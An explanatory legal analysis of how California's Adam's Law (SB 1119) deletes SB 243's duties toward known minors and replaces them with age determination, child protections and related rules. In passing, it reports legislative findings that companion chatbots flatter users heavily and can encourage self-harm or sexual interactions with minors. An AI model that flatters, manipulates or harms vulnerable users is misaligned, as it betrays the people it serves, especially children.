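# How California's Adam's Law replaces SB 243's rules for minors

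## The two laws and the text that was deleted

California has two laws on companion chatbots, which are AI systems that people can talk to as they might to a friend. Senator Steve Padilla, a Democrat from San Diego, wrote both. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the first, Senate Bill 243, on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. He signed the second, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) describes it as part of a set of bills meant to protect children online. SB 1119 is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT.

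Adam's Law leaves most of SB 243 alone. It deletes one subdivision, which gave operators (roughly, those who offer the chatbots to Californians) three duties toward users they know are minors. It also adds a chapter on children's safety to the Business and Professions Code, which also contains SB 243's rules. Most of the new duties begin on 1 July 2027. Both "minor" in SB 243 and "child" in Adam's Law mean anyone under 18.

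### What counts as a companion chatbot

Adam's Law adopts SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot by cross-reference to Section 22601, so it doesn't cover any bot that SB 243 excludes. LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which has the signed wording, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that people use in ordinary language and that gives "adaptive, human-like responses to user inputs". It must also be "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and by "being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions".

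Which products the definition covers depends almost entirely on the word "capable". Replika and Character.AI openly sell companionship, so they clearly fit. OpenAI sells ChatGPT as a general assistant, but the definition has no test of what a product is for. ChatGPT seems to fit if a lonely user can get company from it and it can carry a relationship from one conversation to the next.

The California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), a September 2025 analysis for the Assembly floor, contrasted "general-use models such as ChatGPT" with platforms that market themselves as companions. It also records that TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, objected that the definition covered general-purpose models and wanted it narrowed. TechNet asked whether a model that plays the interviewer in a mock job interview is meeting a social need, and whether drawing on a user's earlier queries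 amounts to sustaining a relationship. Both are fair questions that the signed text leaves unresolved.

By July 2026 the committee staff agreed with TechNet's reading, though not with its complaint. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) states that ChatGPT and Gemini "can also be companion chatbots". The staff's reasons were that many such systems write in the first person, use emotional language, recall earlier chats and can flatter their users heavily. They added that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promoted ChatGPT's ability to "act like a friend". TechNet objected again, this time arguing that any rules would have to suit a productivity assistant that a 17-year-old uses for school work, but the Legislature kept the definition.

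A staff analysis doesn't bind a court. But lawmakers reused the wording after two rounds of warnings about its breadth, and the law is named after a boy who had been talking to ChatGPT, so it would be strange to interpret the law as excluding ChatGPT.

Lawyers who advise companies mostly agree, though they differ somewhat on how far the definition goes. ZwillGen, a law firm, wrote of SB 243 that the definition presumably aims to capture most general-purpose language models on the market. In *Adam's Law*, written for the same firm a few days after the second signing, Eichen and Leong (2026) wrote that the definition covers "some general purpose chatbots". They treat the ability to recall past interactions as a condition. The statute is less clear, because the words "including by" could make a lasting relationship a requirement or just one example of how a bot meets social needs. Which reading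 is right could decide whether either law applies to an assistant with no memory between sessions.

Section 22601 then takes three kinds of bot out:

- **Business and customer service bots.** The exclusion covers a bot "used only for" customer service, a business's operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance.
- **Limited video game bots.** The bot must be a feature of the game and stick to replies about it. It must be unable to discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or to keep up a conversation on anything else outside the game.
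- **Stand-alone voice devices.** This means a speaker with a voice assistant, so long as it does not sustain a relationship across interactions or produce output likely to stir emotional responses.

Customer service was the only exclusion in July 2025, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* (2025) summarized the draft. The exclusions added later are narrow, and so is the original, because it requires that a chatbot be used "only" for customer service. Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*, written before the signing, gives the example of a hotel's virtual concierge. Its main job is booking rooms, which sounds like customer service, but if the hotel gives it a friendly personality and has it remember returning guests, booking may no longer be its only use. ChatGPT does not qualify for this exclusion, since people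 use it for almost anything. A smart speaker could also lose its own exclusion if its maker upgraded it to remember its owner and chat warmly.

### Section 22602 before and after

SB 243's rules about what a chatbot operator must do in conversation are all in Section 22602, the only section of SB 243 that Adam's Law amends.

| Part of Section 22602 | Under SB 243 | After Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
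| (a) | Give a clear notice that the chatbot is artificial, if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it human | Same words |
| (b)(1) | Keep a protocol against suicide and self-harm content, with referral to a hotline or text line for users who express such thoughts; without one, the chatbot may not engage with users | Same words |
| (b)(2) | Publish details of the protocol on the operator's website | Same words |
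| (c)(1) | Tell a known minor that they are interacting with AI | Gone |
| (c)(2) | Remind a known minor, by default and at least every three hours of continuing interaction, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | Gone |
| (c)(3) | Take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for a known minor, or from directly stating that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct | Gone |

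Subdivisions (a) and (b), which protect users of any age, survive word for word. Subdivision (c) is deleted, and nothing replaces it inside the section. In GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), which carries the signed text, the Legislature's lawyers summarize the change as simply deleting the requirements that apply when an operator knows the user is a minor. Another Padilla bill, SB 300, would also amend this section, but it went to the inactive file on 30 August 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026), so the table doesn't need a column for it.

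The notice that remains in (a) is weaker than the one deleted from (c)(1). An operator must give the general notice only if a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human. Under (c)(1), an operator had to make the disclosure to any user it knew was a minor, even if the chatbot was obviously a machine.

The July 2025 draft of SB 243 would have required a notice to every user at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that. The version Newsom signed required the repeated notice only for known minors. Deleting subdivision (c) leaves Section 22602 with no fixed notice interval for any user.

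The official announcement of SB 243 made the sexual content rule sound stricter than it was. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California’s leadership in protecting children* (2025) describes minors as "prevented from viewing sexually explicit images generated by the chatbot". The statute required only "reasonable measures", so an image that got past a decent filter would not by itself have put the operator in breach.

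### What else remains of SB 243

Section 22603 also requires operators to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, beginning on 1 July 2027. Each operator must give the number of crisis referrals it issued in the preceding calendar year and describe its protocols for detecting, removing and responding to suicidal ideation by users, and for keeping the chatbot from responding about suicidal ideation or actions. Operators must measure suicidal ideation with evidence-based methods and leave out anything that identifies a user. The office posts data from the reports online.

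Adam's Law did not replace everything SB 243 had on minors. It leaves Section 22604 unchanged. That section requires an operator to disclose, in the app, the browser or wherever else people reach the platform, that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors". The warning was never part of Section 22602(c) and never depended on knowing anyone's age, so operators must show it to every user, including adults on services that turn children away.

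Section 22605 lets a person who suffers "injury in fact" from a violation of SB 243 sue for an injunction, attorney's fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. Section 22606 makes SB 243's duties cumulative, so complying with them does not excuse anyone from following other laws.

### The new chapter and its narrower operator

The new rules are in Chapter 11.6 of the code, Sections 21810 to 21818, while SB 243's are in Chapter 22.6. Section 21811, which follows the name and definitions, covers finding out users' ages. Section 21812, by far the longest section on operators' duties, contains the risk assessment, the published safety policy, the crisis protocol for children, the default settings and the list of things a chatbot should not do with a child. Section 21812.5 covers notice to parents and the preservation of records when a child is at risk, or after a death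 or serious self-harm. Section 21813 covers advertising and personal data. Section 21814, on audits, appears twice, and which version operates depends on whether AB 1405, a separate bill, becomes law and takes effect by 1 January 2027. The remaining sections set up a complaint channel at the Attorney General's office, provide for lawsuits and penalties, and set out how the chapter fits with other state and federal law. Older commentary is likely to use different section numbers, since today's Section 21812 was Section 22612 in the June 2026 draft.

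The two laws define "operator" slightly differently. Under SB 243, an operator is anyone who offers Californians a companion chatbot *platform*, while under Adam's Law it is anyone who offers them a companion *chatbot*. The difference is probably small in practice. Gunderson Dettmer's *California SB 243* explains that the older law's duties apply to whoever offers the chatbot to the consumer, even if the chatbot relies mostly on another company's model.

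The bigger differences come after that opening phrase. For most of the new chapter, "operator" covers only those who let children in once they have determined users' ages. A company that keeps children out still has to comply with the age rules and publish a description of how it does so, and prosecutors can still sue it for violations, but the rest of the chapter's operating duties don't apply. Adam's Law also excludes two groups outright, and SB 243 has no equivalent for either:

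- a college or other postsecondary institution that makes a companion chatbot available "exclusively for use in educational settings";
- an employer or other entity, when it offers the chatbot only to its own staff and contractors for use at work.

The June draft already contained both exclusions. Because the law also repeals the older duties for everyone, including colleges, the exclusions leave a gap in coverage. They look sensible on their own, since few people would think of a university's study assistant as a companion app.

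Suppose a 17-year-old freshman uses a college's own assistant, which is built on a commercial model and is chatty and remembers students well enough to meet the definition. Under SB 243 as Newsom signed it, the college is an operator. It very likely knows the student's age from the enrollment file, so it must tell the student that the assistant is AI, send a reminder at least every three hours of continuing use, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. Once the repeal takes effect, the college no longer has these duties. The new chapter does not replace them, because it does not treat the college as an operator. For the same reason, the college does not have to follow the new time limits, parental controls, or stricter rules on what a chatbot may say.

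The student still has the protections that SB 243 gives users of any age, the same ones as a classmate who has turned 18: the notice in (a) if the assistant could pass for a person, the crisis protocol, the suitability warning, and the right to sue over violations of those.

The number of students this affects depends on details the text doesn't settle. Some campus bots only answer questions about course documents and may never have been companion chatbots. The new chapter doesn't define "educational settings", so a college could have trouble claiming the exclusion for an assistant that students also use for company in their dorm rooms. The company that supplies the model might itself count as an operator, particularly if students use its app under its own brand. The educational exclusion covers only postsecondary institutions, so a high school's chatbot doesn't qualify. A 17-year-old with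 a summer job is in the same position as the freshman if the employer provides the chatbot only to its staff for work.

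## Why the Legislature replaced the duties instead of amending them

In July 2026, the bill that became Adam's Law still kept SB 243's three duties toward known minors and added a longer set of rules. Lawmakers deleted the old duties in August, in the last weeks of the session. By then, California had considered several other ways to build on SB 243 or go further.

### The ban that Newsom vetoed

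Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064 went through the Legislature alongside SB 243 in 2025 and was much stricter. It would have barred companies from offering children any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of behavior such as encouraging self-harm or violence, or sexually explicit interactions. The Assembly passed an earlier version 59–12 in June 2025, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1064* (2025).

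The word "capable" was a problem because even a carefully trained language model sometimes produces what its developer tried to prevent. Few operators could be sure that their chatbot was incapable of a bad reply, so the safe course would have been to shut minors out. Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025 for roughly this reason, writing that it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of the products. He called the behavior the bill targeted "abhorrent" and promised to work with legislators on a new bill in 2026 that would build on SB 243.

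### The ballot measure

Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that had sponsored AB 1064, then tried to bypass the Legislature. Early in 2026 it joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure, the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act*. The measure would have rewritten SB 243's chapter, with a new title, definitions and several new sections, but without removing the three duties. It expressly kept the right to sue over violations of Section 22602, which contained them.

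The new sections covered more products than SB 243 does. They applied to most publicly available AI systems whose main function is to simulate human conversation, whether or not people could use them for companionship. Providers would have had to estimate users' ages, assess risks to children every year, offer parental controls and pay for independent audits.

The measure was mild in other ways. It defined "severe harm" as significant physical injury due to suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm or threats of violence, which excluded psychological harm that didn't lead to physical injury. Only the Attorney General could have enforced the new sections, with penalties of up to $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 for willful misconduct or false reports. Families could still have sought damages for actual harm under other state laws, but the measure did not protect class actions in the same way.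 It would also have been hard to fix later, because the Legislature could have amended it only by a two-thirds vote in each house and only to further its purposes.

In March 2026 a coalition of child safety, civil society and technology policy groups published an open letter opposing OpenAI writing its own regulations. Children Now, an advocacy group, complained of "numerous loopholes" and limits on enforcement. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee on behalf of five trade groups, also objected that ballot proposals would have limited the Legislature's role. Common Sense Media and OpenAI put the ballot measure on hold.

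Much of the measure survived anyway. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in July that SB 1119 was meant to build on its framework. For example, the measure called for a notice to children that they were dealing with AI, "reinforced periodically during extended interactions", and Adam's Law has nearly the same phrase. The measure also placed that notice next to SB 243's three-hour reminder without reconciling the two, which seems to be where the overlap that companies later complained about in SB 1119 started.

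### SB 300 and the attempt to tighten the duties

Padilla's SB 300 was the only proposal that would have kept and strengthened the three duties. It began in February 2025 as a bill about conflicts of interest among public officials. Padilla replaced its contents on 5 January 2026, four days after SB 243 took effect.

The new version did not change the AI disclosure or the three-hour break reminder. Its main change was a stricter and broader rule on sexual content. It also replaced "knows is a minor" with a requirement of "actual knowledge", which probably changed little. But the summary at the head of the bill, which GovBuddy reproduces with the text, refers to "constructive knowledge", a standard that can cover a company that should have known a user's age but didn't. The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics praised the bill for adopting that standard, although the operative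 text required actual knowledge.

TechNet, the Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed SB 300 together. They argued that nobody had yet seen how SB 243 worked in practice, and that a flat duty to prevent bad content would expose even careful companies to lawsuits. The committee's staff replied in their analysis of SB 300 that if the liability risk was really so large, it raised "significant questions about the safety of these products for minors".

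The bill passed the Senate 38–0 in January and the Assembly privacy committee 12–1 on 1 July, according to LegiScan's *CA SB300*. The Assembly Appropriations Committee approved it 13–0 on 13 August. It then needed only a vote of the full Assembly to return to the Senate or go to the governor.

### SB 1119 as a second set of duties

Padilla introduced SB 1119 on 17 February 2026. AB 2023, by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks and later also Bauer-Kahan, began in the Assembly the same day. The Senate Judiciary Committee called them companion bills, and they were so similar that the authors' statement in the July analysis of SB 1119 is about AB 2023. Both would have added a Chapter 22.6.1 right after SB 243's Chapter 22.6.

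In this form, SB 1119 kept the existing duties and added its own, so an operator that knew a user was 15 would have had to follow both sets. Some of the older rules would have had little effect. For example, the June draft limited a child to two hours of chatting a day unless a parent changed the setting, so the existing reminder after three hours of continuing use would have mattered mainly to children whose parents had raised the limit.

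By July the bill's supporters included Common Sense Media, Children Now, the Los Angeles Unified School District, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the AI policy group Encode. Several groups wanted broader or stricter rules. Oakland Privacy, which would support the bill only with amendments, asked for protections for users of every age. CFT, a union of teachers and other school staff, wanted a clear ban on programming chatbots to simulate affection or friendship with children.

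Most of the organized opposition was conditional. The California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "an important step in the right direction" and liked that the bill let children use AI with safeguards instead of shutting them out. But it opposed the bill unless amended, mainly because it found the definition of psychological harm too vague, the audits too burdensome and the penalties too high. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, objected to the cost for small companies and argued that a ban on excessive flattery could violate the First Amendment.

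Despite its part in the ballot measure, OpenAI was not listed as a supporter or an opponent in July, though it did negotiate over the legislation. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) presents those talks as a change in how the company approaches state regulation of AI.

The Chamber had also raised the overlap with SB 243 in April, when it urged lawmakers to take "a longer view" and learn from the first law before writing a second. The Chamber weakened its point by giving SB 243's starting date as 1 July 2027 in its letter. Only the annual reports begin then, and the rest of the law was already in force.

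### TechNet's four objections

TechNet made the argument about overlap in much more detail. Its letter, which the Assembly committee's July analysis reproduces, listed four places where SB 1119 and SB 243 would apply different rules to the same situation. The last column below compares each with the law as Newsom signed it.

| Overlap | SB 243 | SB 1119 before August | After the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
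| Notices to minors | Reminder at least every three hours | AI notice repeated "periodically" | Resolved: the three-hour rule is gone |
| Crisis protocols | Protocol with referral to crisis services | Separate protocol, with notice to parents in some cases | Still there |
| Sexual content | "Sexually explicit conduct", as federal law defines it | "Obscene matter" and "sexual abuse material" | Resolved: only the newer terms govern what a chatbot may produce for a child |
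| Routes to court | Lawsuits by injured people | Lawsuits by children or their parents, and actions by public prosecutors | Still there, but with fewer SB 243 duties to sue over |

TechNet complained that an operator couldn't tell whether meeting one notice standard would satisfy the other. That problem is gone because the remaining text of Section 22602 sets no interval that could conflict with the new one.

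If the Legislature had amended the duties on sexual content, lawyers would have had to work out which of two legal standards applied to which duty. SB 243's federal definition is still in Section 22601, but because subdivision (c) is gone, it no longer limits what a chatbot may show or say to a minor. The definition is still part of the test for which video game bots fall outside the law.

The deletion left SB 243's crisis protocol requirement, in subdivision (b), in place. An operator that admits children must therefore satisfy both laws when a child talks about suicide. A single document that meets the stricter requirement on each point would presumably be enough. However, Section 21812 expressly lets operators reuse a risk assessment prepared for another law if it is similar enough, but doesn't say the same about crisis protocols.

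TechNet objected that one conversation with a minor could lead to two kinds of private lawsuit and a public prosecution, with nothing to offset one against another. All three remain possible, though the deletion narrows their overlap. A failure to send a three-hour reminder after the deletion takes effect can't support a claim under SB 243, but a failure in the crisis protocol still can, and it may also violate Adam's Law.

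### The August amendment

In July, the committee's staff suggested that the author "may wish to align existing law and this bill", though they did not endorse TechNet's objections. Lawmakers chose to delete subdivision (c). They could instead have written that compliance with the new notice rule would satisfy the old one, moved the new rules into Section 22602, or used SB 300 to bring the older duties into line.

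Legislators removed the duties through an amendment on the Assembly floor, on either 17 or 28 August. The June draft had left Section 22602 unchanged, and LegiScan's *CA SB1119* lists no other amendments between the July hearing and the final vote. It gives the dates of these two amendments but not their contents, so it does not show which one first removed the duties. By 31 August, the bill's title included the change to Section 22602, and the new rules had moved from Chapter 22.6.1 to Chapter 11.6.

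The Legislature's lawyers give no reason for the deletion in their summary of the signed bill (posted on GovBuddy), so any link between the deletion and TechNet's letter is an inference.

This inference is reasonable because the deletion resolves two of the four conflicts in TechNet's letter and came within two months of the staff's suggestion. Industry letters also seem to have influenced this bill before. In April, the Chamber suggested tying two of the listed harms to "privacy rights protected by state or federal law" and to discrimination that violates existing law. By the end of June, the draft included both changes in almost the same words.

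But the drafters could have decided to replace the duties without TechNet. SB 1119 had its own AI notice, time limits and rules on sexual content, so anyone reading it alongside SB 243 would have noticed the duplication. Deleting three short paragraphs was also much simpler than fitting a new system around them. The best explanation for the replacement is probably that the Legislature had already written most of the new rules, as a separate chapter, before it dealt with the old text.

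If TechNet's letter did prompt the change, TechNet did not get quite what it asked for. It had complained in the letter that no record yet showed whether SB 243 was working, and deleting the duties after about a year in force leaves very little time to build one.

### The last two days

On 30 August the Assembly moved SB 300 to its inactive file, where bills wait without a vote, at the request of Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry. The request is weak evidence of her own view of the bill. The California Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2026) shows that the Assembly shelved three other Senate bills at her request the next day, on subjects as different as refineries and nursing facilities.

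The more likely reason is that SB 300 would have tightened the subdivision that SB 1119 was about to delete, so passing both would have left California with contradictory amendments to the same section. This is also an inference from the texts and the timing.

AB 2023 went to the Senate's inactive file on the same day, this time at Padilla's request. It had passed the Assembly 66–8 in May and cleared three Senate committees, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2023*. After its last amendment in June, it still proposed a separate chapter and left Section 22602 unchanged. By then, Wicks and Bauer-Kahan were coauthors of SB 1119, the version that went forward.

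Assembly committees approved SB 1119 by votes of 10–1, 12–2 and 11–1. The full Assembly passed it on 31 August, three days after the last amendment. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes later that day by 39–0, the same vote as in May, when the bill would still have kept all three duties.

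## How an operator learns that a user is a child

SB 243's three duties toward minors applied only when an operator "knows" that a user is a minor. The law didn't define "knows" or require operators to ask users' ages. A company that collected no birth dates could honestly say it knew of no minors on its service, and would then owe the duties to nobody. Asking put a company at a disadvantage, because it then owed the duties to every minor who gave a true birth date.

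The text is also unclear about what counts as knowing, such as whether an operator knows that a user is a child when the user types "I'm in ninth grade" into a chat that no employee reads. *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank, suggests that the answer may depend on what an operator collects about its users and on how SB 243 interacts with the state's newer law on age signals.

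SB 300 wouldn't have helped much, because its operative text required actual knowledge. The Senate Judiciary Committee also described it that way, although the bill's digest was worded more loosely.

### The choice in Section 21811

Adam's Law removes the benefit operators had from not asking users' ages. From 1 January 2027, every operator must either work out how old its users are or give all of them the protections meant for children. An earlier draft required operators to verify ages under the Digital Age Assurance Act, according to the California Legislature's analysis, and lawmakers later added the option of giving every user the children's protections.

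An operator that chooses to determine users' ages starts with the age signal, an age bracket that a phone or computer sends to an app. If the signal doesn't establish a user's age, the operator uses the test in SB 976, California's 2024 law on addictive social media feeds. The test is whether a company has "reasonably determined" that a user is not a minor.

An operator that chooses to protect everyone doesn't have to determine anyone's age. It must give all users the crisis protocol, content rules, data limits and default settings that the law requires for children, and keep the default settings in place until it has actual knowledge that the user is not a child. SB 243 instead let an operator treat a user of unknown age as an adult. Eichen and Leong contrast the new approach with many other states' chatbot laws, which give a minor special protection only if the operator knows the user's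 age or has good reason to know it.

An operator that gives every user the protections for children can loosen only the default settings for a user it actually knows is an adult. The other protections still apply to that user. A company that sells simulated romance could hardly choose this option, though the maker of a homework helper might not mind it.

The drafting also leaves some odd results:

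- Read literally, the text stops an operator that protects everyone from changing a child's default settings even at a parent's request, because the operator would still lack actual knowledge that the user is an adult. Elsewhere the law lets parents change the same settings.
- A face scan that suggests a user is about 35 might support a reasonable determination, but it may not amount to actual knowledge. An operator that protects everyone could therefore need stronger proof of adulthood than one that determines ages.
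- Most of the chapter applies only to operators that allow child users "once age has been determined". An operator that protects everyone never determines age, so it could argue that it owes no risk assessments or audits. Courts would probably reject this, since such an operator plainly does allow children.

### How the age signal works

The signal comes from the Digital Age Assurance Act, which became law in 2025 as AB 1043 and starts on 1 January 2027. The California Legislature's *AB 1043* (2025) describes it as infrastructure that developers can use to comply with other California laws that require age verification. Lawmakers amended it in September 2026 through AB 1856. The signed text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026), sets out the process:

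1. When someone sets up a device, the operating system asks for the birth date or age of the device's primary user. The person answering should be an adult, or a parent if the primary user is under 18.
2. The operating system turns the answer into one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, and 18 or over.
3. When a user downloads and launches an app, its developer must request the signal. The operating system or the app store sends the bracket, without the birth date.
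4. The law then treats the developer as having actual knowledge of the user's age range, even if the developer ignores the signal.

Nobody has to check the answer in the first step, so if a 12-year-old sets up a phone alone and enters an adult's birth date, the phone will identify the user as an adult. A developer that makes a good faith effort to comply isn't liable under the Act for an incorrect signal.

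If the developer has its own "clear and convincing information" that a user's age differs from the signal, it must use that information instead. One example in the Act is a parent telling the developer the age of a child who uses a subaccount. A birth date in the app's own records might also qualify. It is less certain whether a chat log would. This question is important for chatbots because people tell them things that can suggest their age, such as details about their teachers and birthdays.

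Some devices will not send a signal. The duty applies only to operating systems with an account setup feature, and AB 1856 exempts those whose licenses let people copy, modify and redistribute them, such as most versions of Linux. For devices set up before 2027, makers have until July 2027 to add a way to enter the user's age.

### Browsers

The Legislature considered having browsers send signals too, but had dropped the plan by July 2026. The California Assembly Appropriations Committee's *AB 1856* (2026) describes an April version of the bill with a parallel signal for browsers and for websites that other laws require to verify ages. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected in *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (2026) that the bill would make *all* browsers and websites request and collect users' ages.

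The version that Newsom signed covers websites only through apps. Once a developer has received a signal from a device, its knowledge of the user's age also applies to its own website when the user logs in or creates an account there from that device. Another clause extends that knowledge to any platform on which the user may create an account for the same service. That clause doesn't mention the device, so it might cover a login from a school laptop.

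An operator gets no signal from visitors who have never used the app, or from anyone who uses a chatbot that exists only as a website. If it determines these users' ages, it has to use the SB 976 standard.

The cross-reference to that standard is awkward because it directs the operator to rely on "the age determination with respect to the user made pursuant to" SB 976, a determination that a company offering only a chatbot may never have made. SB 976 covers services with personalized feeds of media that users post, and many chatbots don't have such feeds. Eichen and Leong read the reference as borrowing the standard instead of requiring an earlier check. That is the sensible reading, because otherwise many operators that need the fallback couldn't use it.

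SB 976 also distinguishes fewer age groups than the signal does, separating only adults from everyone else. Some of Adam's Law's protections depend on whether a child is under 16, so an operator could correctly refuse to treat a browser user as an adult and still not know which of those protections apply.

### The Attorney General's rules

The standard is in *Health and Safety Code section 27001*, as published by Public.Law. A social media company may currently show a personalized feed to a user unless it has actual knowledge that the user is a minor. From 1 January 2027, it must either have reasonably determined that the user is not a minor or have a parent's consent.

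None of the three related laws that Newsom signed on 10 September 2026 amends Section 27001. Adam's Law only refers to it, AB 1856 amends the Civil Code, and GovBuddy's *AB 1709* (2026) shows that the new age restriction for social media adds separate chapters to other codes.

The detail is supposed to come from regulations that the Attorney General must adopt by 1 January 2027. The state published a proposal on 15 May 2026 and took comments until 30 June. As of late November, the California Department of Justice's *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)* (2026) still listed those comments as under review. After that review, the Office of Administrative Law has 30 working days to examine the final version, so the rules will miss the deadline if it takes all 30. The duty to make a reasonable determination starts in January either way, and companies may have to judge for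 themselves what is reasonable.

The California Department of Justice's *Text of Proposed Regulations* would let companies choose their own method of checking age if it is reasonably effective, consistent and testable. They could estimate age from a face, a voice or behavior, use a cryptographic proof that shows only whether someone is a minor, or check government identification. But they could not require identification or make it the only option.

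The proposal would not let a company rely on a user's own statement that they are an adult, an age limit in its terms of service, or a payment method that minors can get. An inconclusive result would not count as proof of adulthood. The company would also have to consider everything it knows about the user, including guesses it has made for marketing.

The proposal is not very consistent about typed-in ages. The California Department of Justice's *Initial Statement of Reasons* explains that self-declaration doesn't work because minors can easily lie. Yet the proposal accepts an adult age signal as actual knowledge with no further check, even though that signal is also based on an age someone typed in. The best defense is that a parent is more likely to set up a child's phone than to watch the child sign up for an app. That is plausible for a 9-year-old, but much less so for a 16-year-old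 who bought the phone.

It is also unclear how many of these rules would carry over to chatbots. The list of acceptable methods should carry over, because it defines what counts as a reasonable determination. The proposal also gives users a right to appeal when a company wrongly treats them as minors. Adam's Law has no appeal process of its own, so if that right doesn't carry over, an adult whom a chatbot company mistakes for a teenager might have no guaranteed way to correct the error.

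### One 15-year-old, three ways in

Suppose a 15-year-old uses the same chatbot on his own phone, in a browser and on his mother's tablet. His parents entered his real age on his phone. The operator allows children to use the chatbot, never asks for birth dates, and chooses to determine users' ages under Adam's Law.

| How he reaches the chatbot | Under SB 243 | Under Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
| App on his own phone | The operator probably doesn't know his age and owes him none of the three duties | The signal puts him in the 13-to-15 bracket, so he gets the child protections |
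| Browser on a library computer, without logging in | Same result | There is no signal, so he gets the child protections unless the operator reasonably determines that he is an adult |
| App on his mother's tablet, using her account | Same result | The signal is for an adult, so the operator will probably treat him as one |

If the operator had asked his age and he had answered truthfully, SB 243 would have protected him wherever he logged in to his own account.

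The new system is weakest when a child uses their mother's tablet, because the signal describes the device's primary user, not whoever is holding it. The Digital Age Assurance Act also imposes no liability arising from another person's use of a shared device. That exemption doesn't cover liability under Adam's Law, but an operator that followed the signal would have a good argument that it had determined age as Section 21811 requires.

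The result could change if he logs in to his own account on the tablet. The operator has already linked that account to a signal for a 13-to-15-year-old, so it has information that conflicts with the tablet's adult signal. The operator should probably continue to treat him as a child.

### Operators that bar children

An operator can also determine users' ages and refuse to serve children. It then has to follow only the age rules and publish a description of how it does so. Adam's Law doesn't force operators to exclude minors, as Newsom worried AB 1064 might, but it makes excluding them cheaper than serving them.

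Some children will get past age checks. If a 15-year-old passes a reasonable check, the operator has probably not broken the new law, and the child gets only the protections that SB 243 gives to users of any age. If the operator only asked visitors to confirm that they were 18, it has probably violated Section 21811, and a public prosecutor could sue. The child could not sue under Adam's Law for the failed check, because the private right of action covers only certain duties of operators that admit children.

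An operator might also learn later that a user is a child. Under SB 243, once the operator knew a user was a minor, it owed him all three duties, even if its terms of service banned minors. Adam's Law is less clear about the effect of a ban. An operator that promptly removes the child still bars children. One that knowingly lets him stay arguably allows child users, which would make the whole chapter apply. Otherwise, a company could avoid the child protections with a ban it never enforced.

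### Privacy and accuracy

To identify which users are children, an operator has to learn something about the adults too. CCIA (2026), the trade association for computer and communications companies, warned that the proposed SB 976 rules would encourage people to share identification or biometric data, which thieves could steal. It also objected to the cost for small companies and to imperfect age estimation. The Digital Age Assurance Act, which governs the age signal, doesn't require anyone to verify ages, but EFF expects the threat of penalties to push operating system providers and app stores to do so.

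EFF's prediction could come true, but the Act gives companies some reasons to resist the pressure. It protects operating systems and app stores that make a good faith effort to comply from liability for incorrect signals, and it doesn't require them to collect more personal information than they need to produce the signal.

Under the proposed SB 976 rules, companies could collect only the data they need for an age check, could not use it for anything else, and would have to delete it afterward. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, praised the proposal in its *SB 976 Rulemaking Comments* (2026) as protective of both privacy and speech.

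The Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Submits Comments to Inform California Children's Social Media Protections Rulemaking Process* notes that the restriction on using the data is narrower than the one in the statute and could have unintended effects. For example, a company that runs both a social network and a chatbot might have to scan the same user's face twice if it can't reuse an age check from one for the other.

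Accuracy is harder to judge. The proposal gives an example of the error rates that a company might report, meaning the share of minors whom its system mistakes for adults:

| Age of the minor | Example maximum error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 0.1% |
| 8 to 13 | 1% |
| 14 or 15 | 2% |
| 16 | 8% |
| 17 | 15% |

These figures are illustrations, not binding limits or measurements of any product. They leave out inconclusive results and users who refuse the check. They still show how much error the state might tolerate. A system that just met them would let through 20 of every 1,000 15-year-olds and 150 of every 1,000 17-year-olds.

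The example sets no maximum for the opposite mistake of treating adults as minors. A company could catch more 17-year-olds by requiring users to look at least 25, but many people in their early twenties would then have to prove their age another way. The proposal would let companies publish both kinds of error, which would make this trade-off visible.

### Free speech and the courts

Age checks can also burden speech, because adults may have to give up anonymity to read or say something lawful. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, made this argument against SB 976 and said the law would force mass collection of sensitive data from adults and minors.

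The courts have not yet decided whether the age checks are constitutional. In September 2025, the federal appeals court for California refused to rule on them in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, finding the challenge premature because the state had not yet issued its regulations (Nelson, 2025). Whether a check is constitutional may depend on the method it uses. The lower court had pointed to tools that estimate age without asking the user for anything, which would deter fewer adults than an identification check.

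Meta, TikTok and Google then challenged the restrictions on personalized feeds in their own cases. In August, Davila (2026) refused to block Section 27001(a) for them in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*. He found that the companies had not shown their feeds to be expressive, because the algorithms predict what will keep a user engaged and are "merely a mirror" of the user's interests. This reasoning had little to do with age checks. Later that month he also declined to block the provisions during the companies' appeal, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026).

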